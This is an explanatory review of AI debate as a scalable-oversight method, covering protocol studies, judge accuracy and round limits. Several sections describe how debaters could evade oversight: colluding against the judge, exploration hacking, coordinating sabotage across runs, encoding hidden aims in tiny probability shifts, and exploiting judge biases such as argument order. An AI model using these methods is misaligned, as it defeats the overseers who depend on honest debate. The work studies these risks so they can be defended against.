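Part of the harm from competition comes from forcing debaters to disagree. The competitive protocol held a debate on every response, so even if both models spotted an error, one of them had to argue there was none. The collaborative protocol skipped the debate when the initial answers matched. Adding the same rule to the competitive protocol improved its scores, but they were still below the collaborative protocol's for every pair.

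The transcripts are consistent with debate hacking. Competitive debaters misread the task requirements in their own favour and made overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed". Consensus-seeking debaters often repeated each other almost word for word. An independent model rated the claims made about disputed responses. Competitive transcripts had the largest share of claims contradicted by the evidence, and collaborative transcripts had the largest share of claims supported by it.

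It is harder to say how much of the small advantage over consensus comes from the goal itself. The collaborative prompt also told debaters to quote the source text, state their confidence and name a possible weakness in their own argument. With Llama as judge and GPT-4o-mini as the other debater, removing all three requirements lowered a single-run score of about 86.2 to 85.6. The main results give 85.5 for consensus debate with the same pair, so almost no advantage remained. (The paper's discussion of this test compares 85.6 with a consensus score of 75.4, which doesn't match its main results.)

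The collaborative debates outscored a vote over repeated answers from both models, which most debates fail to do. They did so even when the vote used 28 model calls, by which point its score had levelled off at about 82. But this comparison also used F2, so the debates may have scored higher partly because they were more likely to call a response wrong.

Chen and colleagues also tried a pair of small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on other tasks. The collaborative pair, in which the models tried to inform, solved six of 30 competition maths problems (20%) at the largest budget, compared with four (13.3%) for the better single model. It let through 0.3% or less of harmful requests, depending on the budget, compared with 20–23% for the consensus-seeking pair and 7–30% for the competitive one. The result on harmful requests is the largest advantage for informing in the paper, and it would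 be worth testing with stronger models.

### Is "inform the judge" an incentive?

Chen and colleagues set all three goals with prompts and did no training, so debaters faced no penalty for failing to win. An equilibrium describes agents that keep adjusting until they can't do any better, but a model prompted to "convince the judge" may just imitate the overconfident advocates in its training data. The poor results from telling debaters to win are good evidence against that kind of prompt, but weaker evidence about debaters whose training rewards them for winning.

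The collaborative prompt keeps some of the contest, since it still assigns each debater an answer to defend. The debater must then propose two to four checks that could settle the question, apply each check to both answers, and respond to its opponent's strongest correct point. An operator can ask for all of this without believing that the models share a goal.

Chen and colleagues suggest turning the instruction into an incentive by training debaters with a reward for the information they add. This is possible on questions with an answer key. In the worked case, Bob's message raised the judge's probability for the correct answer from 40% to 67%, and a trainer could reward that increase. When nobody knows the answer, the trainer can't tell whether a message moved the judge towards the truth, so rewarding any movement would again reward persuasion.

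A shared reward also creates a problem, because debaters who both gain when the judge seems well informed may find it easier to create that impression together than to expose each other's mistakes. Rewarding agreement during training has a similar weakness.

### When debaters work together against the judge

*Collusion* means that debaters cooperate for a shared benefit at the expense of the judge's accuracy. It differs from conformity because a conforming agent needs no plan and gets nothing in return. Colluding debaters may hold opposite answers to the end while one withholds the objection that would have defeated the other.

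Measures of agreement can therefore miss collusion completely. Hiding the agents' answers from each other may reduce conformity, but it won't stop two debaters from cooperating if both expect to benefit. Debaters can also miss the same error without cooperating, because their training left them with the same blind spot.

A zero-sum reward removes the gain from collusion within a single debate. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, the rewards add up to 1 whatever the debaters say, so no joint plan can make both better off. If Alice agrees to hide Bob's mistake, she gives up her chance of winning.

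The debaters could try taking turns winning over a series of debates. If they are equally skilled, each can expect to win five out of ten whether they take turns or play honestly. But when it is Alice's turn to lose, she can expose Bob's error and win an extra debate. Bob can threaten to go back to honest play, but Alice would still expect to win half the remaining debates, the same as under the deal. Unequal skill doesn't help, because a debater who could win seven out of ten honestly would give up two wins by taking turns.

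So these debaters gain nothing by colluding, but if they are equally skilled, taking turns winning doesn't lower their average reward either. Any small benefit from outside the debate can then make collusion worthwhile. The invented figures below show each debater's average reward per debate.

| Rewards and costs | Honest contest | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
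| The same, plus 0.2 each for agreeing | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The same as the first row, minus 0.1 for the effort of finding flaws | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The same as the first row, plus 0.3 each if the judge accepts a wrong answer that both prefer | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Irving and colleagues considered a bonus like the one in the second row, which would reward both debaters for acting honestly. Nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward beforehand, so the debaters could collude by telling lies that sound consistent with each other. The effort in the third row might be a penalty for long replies, which an operator could add to save money without realising that it makes silence more attractive.

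The last row is most troubling when both debaters are copies of one model. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same weights for both, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies the other can't refute. But if training has given that model an aim of its own, both copies will probably share it. Irving and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a debater hacks the software so that both sides win forever. Its opponent could still win an honest debate by reporting the attack, but would have much less reason to report it if it could share the benefit.

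### Coordinated failure in a safety case

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research system is safe to use inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch covers several kinds of coordinated failure.

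Human time is scarce, so the training process would use a model that simulates human judgement as the judge. This model could deliberately misrepresent what people would decide, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. Buhl and colleagues propose testing whether the judge is capable of the reasoning and deception this would take. They leave open whether an argument based on such tests can work for a very capable judge.

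Debaters might also avoid good moves during training, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, a model may never use a certain counterargument so that people don't learn of it, and training then can't reinforce it. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If Alice's reward barely falls, Bob has found no important weakness, which is evidence that she was already playing as well as she could. The test is less convincing if Bob also has a reason to avoid good moves. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee adequate exploration, and they call this a major gap.

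Coordination between separate runs would weaken the argument further. In the sketch, the research system works in an isolated datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, before the operators reset it. The sketch assumes that every remaining error does as much damage as possible, and argues that one run can't contain enough errors to sabotage the research. But if sabotage takes ten harmful errors and each run makes at most two, five coordinated runs could make enough between them.

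A system might interfere with the memory reset. Even if the reset works, copies might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. If each concludes that a certain false result is worth defending, all of them may defend it.

A developer would have to rule out these risks, but Buhl and colleagues do not claim to have observed them. They also say that current techniques don't make the overall argument strong. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) reports collusion between language-model agents in other competitive settings. For debate itself, the evidence is almost entirely theoretical. Neither Irving and colleagues nor Buhl and colleagues report an experiment in which two debaters colluded against a judge, and there may not be one yet. Operators therefore have no estimate of how often debaters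 collude, and little reassurance about debaters with long training and a stake in the outcome.

### Winning honestly while pursuing another aim

A debater can also pursue a hidden aim without its opponent's help. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, CSIRO, September 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, so the debater arguing this deserves to win. But it can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, which the judge was not asked to consider. The verdict is correct and every statement may be true, but the judge also ends up with a belief about the cause that the debater wanted it to have.

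Their mathematical model uses cross-examination. One debater writes out a computation that involves chance, reporting a probability at each step, and the other may challenge a report that looks wrong. Honest estimates vary a little, so the rules must allow small errors. The first debater can exploit this by shifting every report slightly up if a hidden fact is true and slightly down if it is false.

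Each shift is too small to challenge, but together they act like a biased coin. One toss says almost nothing about the bias, while a very large number of tosses reveals it. Holland and colleagues show that the information available to the judge about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to

Δ² × *T*

where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of steps. The growth stops once little uncertainty about the hidden fact is left.

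Holland and colleagues call each step a round, but a step can be as small as one token of text, so the result concerns very long written computations rather than a few exchanges between debaters. Under the paper's constants, shifts below 1/2,400 change the debater's chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points in the least sensitive computations it covers. At that size, Δ² × *T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps, which suggests how long the computations would need to be. A debater willing to accept more risk of losing could use larger shifts and would need fewer steps.

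The proposed defence lets the opponent challenge a persistent drift as well as a single bad report. It compares the average error over the last *W* steps with a limit that shrinks as *W* grows. A debater whose constant shift is large enough for this check to catch wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time. This guarantee covers the small shifts that the original rules always allow only if the window is longer than 256 steps. A longer window catches smaller shifts but gives the verifier more work.

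Holland and colleagues studied only one way to pass on information, and they don't claim that their defence stops others. Because the check uses an average, a debater might avoid it by alternating upward and downward shifts in a pattern. The theory also measures what a judge could learn from the transcript, not what a person would notice or believe. The paper includes no experiments with language models. Ordinary arguments give debaters much more freedom than small changes to probabilities do, so the bridge example may be closer to the practical risk than the formula is.

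### Safeguards and their limits

For debaters that are prompted rather than trained, instructions to inform the judge look safer than instructions to win. Prompts should include a request for checks that could go against either side, and the system should record objections even if the debaters later agree. These measures don't force a model to be honest, and the error-detection results are too weak to justify skipping a comparison with a single model.

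When training does use rewards, keeping them zero-sum removes the most obvious reason for debaters to collude. Bonuses and penalties that seem unrelated to the verdict, such as those for politeness, brevity or agreement, need to be zero-sum too. But an operator controls only the rewards in the game, and a zero-sum score can't cancel a preference that both debaters already have.

A graded score can also discourage debaters from gambling on misleading arguments. Irving and colleagues point out that a debater who expects to lose an all-or-nothing contest may take such a gamble because it has little to lose. With graded scoring, the judge could give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and give Bob the same number with the opposite sign. Kovařík and Carey use a version for questions with numerical answers, in which each debater's score is its opponent's distance from the judge's final estimate minus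 its own distance. If Alice says 0.8, Bob says 0.4 and the judge settles on 0.7, Alice gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and Bob gets −0.2. A debater then has no reason to take a gamble that lowers its expected score. But the judge has to give meaningful grades, and if the debaters can mislead it, the grades will be misleading too.

Using different models, clearing their memory between debates, and giving them no way to communicate outside the transcript each make a shared aim less likely. However, different models may not be equally strong, and the weaker one may be unable to refute the other's lies. Models from different companies can also share errors, and debaters with different training histories can still respond to the same badly designed bonus.

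Operators can test whether debaters stay silent about each other's errors by planting an error in one debater's case, on a question with a known answer, and measuring how often the opponent exposes it. A low rate shows a problem, but the opponent may have either missed the error or chosen to ignore it. If a separate critic given the same case finds the error easily, and the opponent is just as capable, the opponent's silence is suspicious. A high rate is less informative if the debaters can recognise planted errors and behave differently on real questions.

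To counter hidden aims, Holland and colleagues suggest limiting the length of the interaction, restricting who can read the transcript, or changing how precisely debaters report their estimates. Each of these can remove useful evidence along with the unwanted signal. A judge can also write down the question it has to answer before reading, and treat any conclusion it reaches about something else as unproven. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if the judge notices when it has reached such a conclusion.

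Colluding debaters can't change a hard oracle's verdict, but in most designs the oracle checks only disputed claims, so they can keep a false claim from being checked by not disputing it. An operator can catch some of these false claims by checking a random sample of undisputed claims. If one of twenty undisputed claims is false, checking five at random will find it a quarter of the time.

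## Persuasive wrong answers and the judge who hears them

When no oracle can check a claim, a judged debate is only as reliable as its judge. Even if the debaters don't collude, the judge can pick the wrong answer because the side defending it argues better. Irving and colleagues hoped this would be rare, because a lie should be easier to refute than to tell. Researchers have been testing that hope on real judges since 2022. The results depend heavily on what the judge could have worked out alone and on what the researchers compared debate with.

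### Debates about a text the judge has not read

The first tests with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write convincing arguments for the right answer to a question and for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the full text then saw both arguments. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

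In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a hard question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked any quotation that matched the text. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Over 154 debates, judges picked the right answer 84% of the time.

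The comparison condition was *consultancy*, in which one expert argues for an answer unopposed. The expert defended the right answer about half the time, and the judge didn't know when. Judges were right in 74% of 96 consultancies, and chance would not easily explain the difference from debate (p = 0.04).

Each condition produced about 25 wrong verdicts, but for different reasons. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest expert. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. The most common fault in the failed debates, at 46%, was that the honest debater left out something important. In 38% of the failed debates, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made.

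When Michael and colleagues ran the same test with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges found the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled their judges 40% of the time. A judge who does well against a poor liar may therefore do much worse against a skilled one.

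Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made model debaters more convincing without training them. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and then, with a different prompt, selected the one most likely to persuade a judge. The questions were again about stories the judge had not read. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

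| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Quanta Magazine gave 54% as the score for judges with no debate, but that is the consultancy figure. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered much, but not all, of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing the story.

### Does persuasive skill favour the truth?

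A more persuasive debater can make a better case for the truth or for a lie. To see which effect was larger, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters and gave each two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. One rating covered debates in which it defended the right answer, and the other covered debates in which it defended the wrong one. When two copies of a debater meet, the predicted chance that the right answer wins is

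1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*A*/400</sup>)

where *A* is the rating for right answers minus the rating for wrong ones. If *A* is 0, the judge might as well toss a coin. An advantage of 200 points gives the right answer a 76% chance.

*A* was larger for more persuasive debaters, so judges became more accurate as debaters improved. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the expert became more persuasive, because nobody rebutted the expert when it was dishonest. This is the best early evidence that competition between debaters can make persuasive skill help judges reach the truth.

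The debaters could also quote the story. A tool checked each quotation, and the judge had instructions to trust only those it confirmed. An honest debater could therefore prove part of its case, while a dishonest one had to rely on accurate quotations that suggested a false answer. The experiment doesn't show that honest debaters would have the same advantage if the judge had no way to check what the debaters said.

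*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same trend on nine sets of questions, most of which had no hidden source text. The right answer was usually easier to argue for, but on the text questions without a hidden source, that advantage did not clearly grow as the debaters became more persuasive.

### How the consultancy comparison can flatter debate

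Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat if the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time, because a judge who simply believes the consultant will score 50%. An ordinary AI assistant usually gives the answer it thinks is right. With such an adviser, the judge's accuracy depends on how often the adviser is right:

accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Here *q* is the share of questions on which the adviser defends the right answer, *a* is the judge's accuracy on those questions, and *b* is the judge's accuracy on the rest. In the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, *b* was 60% and overall accuracy was 74%, which implies that *a* was about 88%. If the consultants had defended the right answer nine times out of ten, the judges would have scored about 85%, slightly above the 84% for debate.

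This calculation slightly favors consultancy, because an expert's honest mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, where the judge is also weaker. Still, Kenton and colleagues found much the same thing when they looked separately at cases where a model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text and 84% of the other text questions. On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate with such a consultant than with a debate in which an opponent attacked the model's choice.

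But when the model had chosen a wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate than with a consultant. They also rejected some right answers that they would have accepted from a consultant. Someone who mainly wants high average accuracy may do better with a single good consultant. Debate makes more sense when accepting a confident wrong answer would do serious harm, or when the verdicts will be used as training data, since a model trained on them learns to repeat whatever the judge accepts.

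### When the judge has the same information

A judge who can see the whole problem might not need the debaters. The fairest comparison is therefore with the judge's own unaided answer. Kenton and colleagues made it on mathematics, logic, science and general-knowledge questions, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without the debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better with it.
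- For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the difference could have been chance.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did better without it.

Debate beat consultancy on these tasks too, but that comparison alone doesn't show how little debate added. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the weakest judge couldn't use the arguments, while the strongest had little to learn from debaters that were copies of itself. They also point out that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions directly, so a judge trained to do it might do better.

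*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more specific account of when debate helps a judge. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and argues for it. A second copy of the model acts as critic and says whether it agrees, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

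They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. This penalises a judge who approves everything. If 60% of solutions are correct, such a judge gets 60% accuracy but only 37.5% macro-F1. The last column of the table gives the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, from adding the critic.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from critic |
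|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be chance. The gain in the first row also depends on the prompt, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one. Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced the rate at which judges approved incorrect solutions, by 7 to 10 points. The rate at which they rejected correct solutions changed little. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment.

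Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions distinguished the pairs that benefited from those that didn't. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. If a critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, a useful judge works through the program with an empty list. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked much less once they had a critic's opinion to read, and tended to report the disagreement without testing it. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited, because it was about nine points for both the gpt-oss models and the two larger Qwen models, but only the Qwen judge gained from the critic.

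The study can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and both conditions held or failed together in each. The critics could also say what they thought, so none had to defend a solution it believed was wrong. The results therefore show when a judge can use an honest critic, but they are weaker evidence of how the same judge would handle a skilled, dishonest one.

### People and models judging the same debates

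Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and model judges on claims about science and technology, with no hidden text. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had only funded research and then decided such flights were not viable. The debater for the false side argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Its opponent pointed to Concorde, but the judge had no way to check either claim.

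The human experiments used answers from 507 people. Each person picked a statement before and after the session, so the earlier transition table also applies to judges. The counts below follow from the published percentages. Model judges saw each debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped.

| Judge and format | Right before | Right after | Right verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts repaired |
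|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.30% | 57.61% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| People, consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.85% | 90.40% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.84% | 91.33% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.36% | 84.85% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
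| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.38% | 76.56% | 22 of 162 | 7 of 30 |

People's accuracy improved by 16 points after a debate (p = 0.028) but did not improve after a consultancy. Consultancy still raised their confidence by 16 points on a 100-point scale.

The 92 people in the debate condition started below 50% accuracy, and their final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Another 232 people read debates and gave a verdict before joining a group discussion. Across all 324, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That is clearly above chance, but the gain is closer to ten points than 16, and the judges were still wrong on about two questions in five. The judges in the story experiments, who could rely on confirmed quotations, did far better.

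Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a related claim that the debate had not covered. Of 89 people, 58.4% picked the right statement about that claim, which is not clearly better than guessing. Before the debate, 50.6% had been right about the debated claim, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure improvement because they come from different questions.

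GPT-5.2 was the only model judge with a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.044). Sonnet 4's fall after debate was not significant (p = 0.068), but its fall after consultancy was (p = 0.041).

The counts only partly support the paper's title, which suggests that people are better than models at learning from a debate. Sonnet 4 lost 10.5% of its right verdicts, exactly the same rate as people in the debate condition. It corrected a smaller share of its wrong verdicts (18%, against 35% for people), but it also had far more right verdicts to lose. By the break-even formula, a judge with the human rates gains from debate only if its initial accuracy is below about 77%, and people started well below that. A judge with the same rates who started at 85% would have fallen to about 81%.

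A knowledgeable judge can still benefit from debate, as GPT-5.2 did. It abandoned about 1% of its right verdicts and corrected 43% of its wrong ones. Its initial accuracy was almost the same as Sonnet 4's, so an operator couldn't have told from unaided accuracy which of the two to use as the judge.

### Judge hacking

*Judge hacking* means winning a debate by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. For example, if a judge always believes claims that come with exact figures, a dishonest debater can add exact figures to a false claim. Random errors are much less useful to the debater, who can't predict them.

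Carro and colleagues found that small open-weight models tended to favor whichever argument came first when judging debates. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B fell from 67.7% to 27.3%. Each of these judges must have changed its verdict in at least 40% of debates merely because the arguments had swapped places. This order effect also explains much of the apparent damage from debate. Gemma's accuracy was 72.3% before debate and averaged 47.5% across the two orders after it. Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect.

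Randomising the order stops one side from always benefiting, and Kenton and colleagues found that it gave the same average accuracy as judging every question in both orders. But the judge is still biased, so each verdict depends partly on luck. Using both orders takes twice as much judging, but it shows which verdicts change with the order, and an operator can send those debates to someone else.

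Judges' existing beliefs also cause systematic error. Judges who began with a false general belief, such as that reliable supersonic aircraft have never existed, were right 20.0% of the time before a debate and 44.4% after it. Those who began with the true belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. The debates helped the misinformed judges more, but their accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.

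To study this in models, Carro and colleagues prompted the judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. With the false belief, Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges were supposed to speak from their assigned perspective but change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. Some may have prioritized staying in character, so these figures may overstate how strongly a model would resist correcting its own mistake.

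A judge's confidence only sometimes helps identify errors. Among human judges, verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. Model judges with an assigned belief were more confident when their verdict agreed with it, and this agreement affected their confidence more than whether the verdict was right. Even in the successful human debates about stories, judges who gave at least 95% confidence were wrong 12% of the time.

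### Panels of judges

One proposed defence is a jury. Carro and colleagues summarise a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), which argues that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. As with a panel of debaters, a jury helps only if its members have different weaknesses, because a dishonest debater who finds a blind spot that all the judges share wins every vote.

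Voting worked fairly well for people. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took the majority verdict. Accuracy was 43.1% before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. The simple vote was about as accurate as three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time, which is close to the individual average.

Three to ten minutes of group discussion after the debate did not improve individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Average confidence rose by about five points.

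The model panels had three or seven judges. In the uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Sonnet 4, and prompts gave just over half of them one general belief and the rest the opposite one. The judges read the debate, gave a verdict, discussed it for three rounds and voted again. Judges in the minority were more likely to change their verdict, as conformity would predict. In three-judge panels, 25.1% of them did, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority's figure rose to 53.8%.

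Correct minority judges gave way more often than wrong ones in uniform panels, and this reversed in diverse panels, where the judges ran on different models:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference between uniform and diverse panels is statistically significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21). The pattern also doesn't prove that wrong arguments were more persuasive in the uniform panels, because the judges with a false belief may have followed their prompts more closely, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. The diverse judges also had different demographic personas, so the mix of models alone may not explain the improvement.

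Deliberation raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of uniform seven-judge panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, but that drop could be due to chance. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably change its final accuracy.

Requiring consensus lowered the accuracy of uniform three-judge panels from 49.0% to 44.0%. Some of that loss comes from the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong. An operator could instead treat a failure to agree as a reason to seek help. On this evidence, the sensible default is to collect separate verdicts and count them. Discussion may be worth testing if the judges run on different models.

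### What to check before appointing a judge

To test whether debate helps a judge, evaluators can first measure its unaided accuracy on questions with known answers, using the same kind of question and the same information it will have in use. They can then run the debates and count how many verdicts change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. A judge that scores 85% unaided can gain at most 15 percentage points from debate and could lose far more, so it has to be hard to mislead. Evaluators should also measure the judge's accuracy with a single adviser that gives its honest answer, since debate would replace that simpler system, which needs less compute.

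The next check compares how well the judge and the debaters can judge answers. Both get the same set of proposed answers, some of them wrong, and are asked which are correct. If the debaters do no better than the judge, the results from Elasky and colleagues suggest that the debate will add little. If they do better, a sample of the judge's reasoning can show whether it tests their claims. A judge that simply adopts a stronger model's opinion may score well in this check, but it gives no protection if that model is deceptive.

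Some biases are easy to test directly:

- Swap the order of the arguments and count how many verdicts change.
- Lengthen one side's argument without adding evidence. Khan and colleagues imposed strict word limits because model judges favoured longer arguments.
- Rewrite the wrong side's case in a more confident tone and keep its content the same.
- Choose questions that touch on misconceptions the judge is known to hold, and score them separately.
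- If the judge is a model, include debaters from its own family and from others, because it may favour text that resembles its own.

Tests of the judge should include debates in which the wrong side argues better. Ordinary test debates contain few of these, especially when the debaters are models trained to be honest. One way to produce them is to write 16 versions of each argument for the wrong answer and keep the most persuasive, but write only one for the right answer. Another is to assign the wrong answer to the stronger of two models. People who don't know the answers can confirm which side sounds more convincing.

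The score on these debates is worth reporting separately because an average would hide it. With 100 such debates, the margin of error is about ten points either way. A judge that gets 85% of ordinary debates right and 40% of these may be adequate for debaters that have only been prompted to argue. It would be a poor choice for training debaters, because training would reward them for producing more debates like the ones it gets wrong. Some false arguments will defeat even a careful judge because the opponent can't find the flaw either, and choosing a different judge can't fix that.

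## How many rounds to allow

The main reason to allow more rounds is that some false arguments survive until someone rebuts them, which takes another turn. In a judged debate, the honest side may need one turn to expose a lie and another to rebut the excuse for it. In a peer debate, an agent that accepts a bad argument in Round 1 can recover in Round 2 if another agent points out the mistake.

Stopping early limits conformity, drift and compute use. The agents see one another's answers again in every round, so an agent that is right but outnumbered has to resist the majority each time. A long discussion can also drift away from the question. For the three-agent debate in the earlier estimate, a cap of one round instead of three reduces the compute from the equivalent of about 23 independent answers to about 10. In judged debates, a longer transcript also makes the hidden aims that Holland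 and colleagues describe easier to pursue.

### When collapses begin

Li and colleagues recorded the round in which the majority first turned wrong in each collapse. Of the 253 collapses in their largest count, 149 (59%) began in Round 1, 47 in Round 2 and 57 in Round 3. The share that began in Round 1 was 70% for Qwen3-4B, 60% for Phi-4-mini and 50% for Llama-3.1-8B.

A cap of one round could therefore prevent at most 104 of these collapses, fewer than half. It would also create some new ones, because a majority that goes wrong in Round 1 and recovers by Round 3 would count as a collapse if the debate stopped after Round 1.

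The cap would also prevent any corrections that happen in later rounds. In the 1,256 debates that include the rerun Qwen models, stopping after Round 1 would have prevented about six of the 22 collapses and about six of the 23 corrections, leaving aside debates that changed direction more than once. Accuracy would have been about the same, with two fewer rounds of computation.

A run of 200 debates with GPT-5.4-mini showed the same pattern. The majority answer changed in 12 debates in Round 1, then in only one debate in each later round. Nine of the ten corrections came in Round 1, and the only collapse came in Round 3.

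Li and colleagues provide a little evidence on longer debates. They ran five other commercial and open models for four rounds. The panels had lost 5 of 782 correct majorities after Round 3 and 9 after Round 4. Three of the four extra losses came from Mistral Small 4. The paper reports corrections for these runs only after Round 4, so the fourth round may have produced as many corrections as losses.

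### What skipping the debate would cost

The strictest cap is zero rounds. Li and colleagues tested it by replaying saved debates and using each panel's first majority answer instead of its last, which they call freezing the debate. In the 6,525 small-model debates mentioned earlier, this would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

That count treats a collapse and a lost correction as equally bad. An operator who disagrees can give them different weights:

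value of freezing = *w*<sub>coll</sub> × collapses prevented − *w*<sub>corr</sub> × corrections lost

Freezing breaks even when this is zero, which happens when

*w*<sub>coll</sub> / *w*<sub>corr</sub> = corrections lost / collapses prevented = 804 / 251 ≈ 3.2

So skipping these debates pays only if one collapse costs as much as about 3.2 corrections. The ratio varies enormously between models, however.

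| Model | Debates | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 | 174 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 | 461 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 | 71 | 23.7 |
| All | 6,525 | 251 | 804 | 3.2 |

The pooled figure of 3.2 is a poor guide to any one of these models. Qwen3-4B accounted for more than half of the lost corrections. With Llama, an operator who considers a collapse even 15% worse than a missed correction would do better without the debate.

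A collapse and an uncorrected wrong majority both leave the user with a wrong answer, so if all wrong answers do the same damage, the ratio should be 1. The best reason for a higher ratio is that people may be less likely to catch an error after a debate. Suppose reviewers miss 90% of wrong answers that a panel has come to agree on, but only 30% of wrong answers that came from a split first vote. A collapse that ends in agreement would then do three times as much damage, on average, as leaving a split panel's error alone, which is still just short of 3.2. Many wrong first majorities are also unanimous, which would bring the ratio down.

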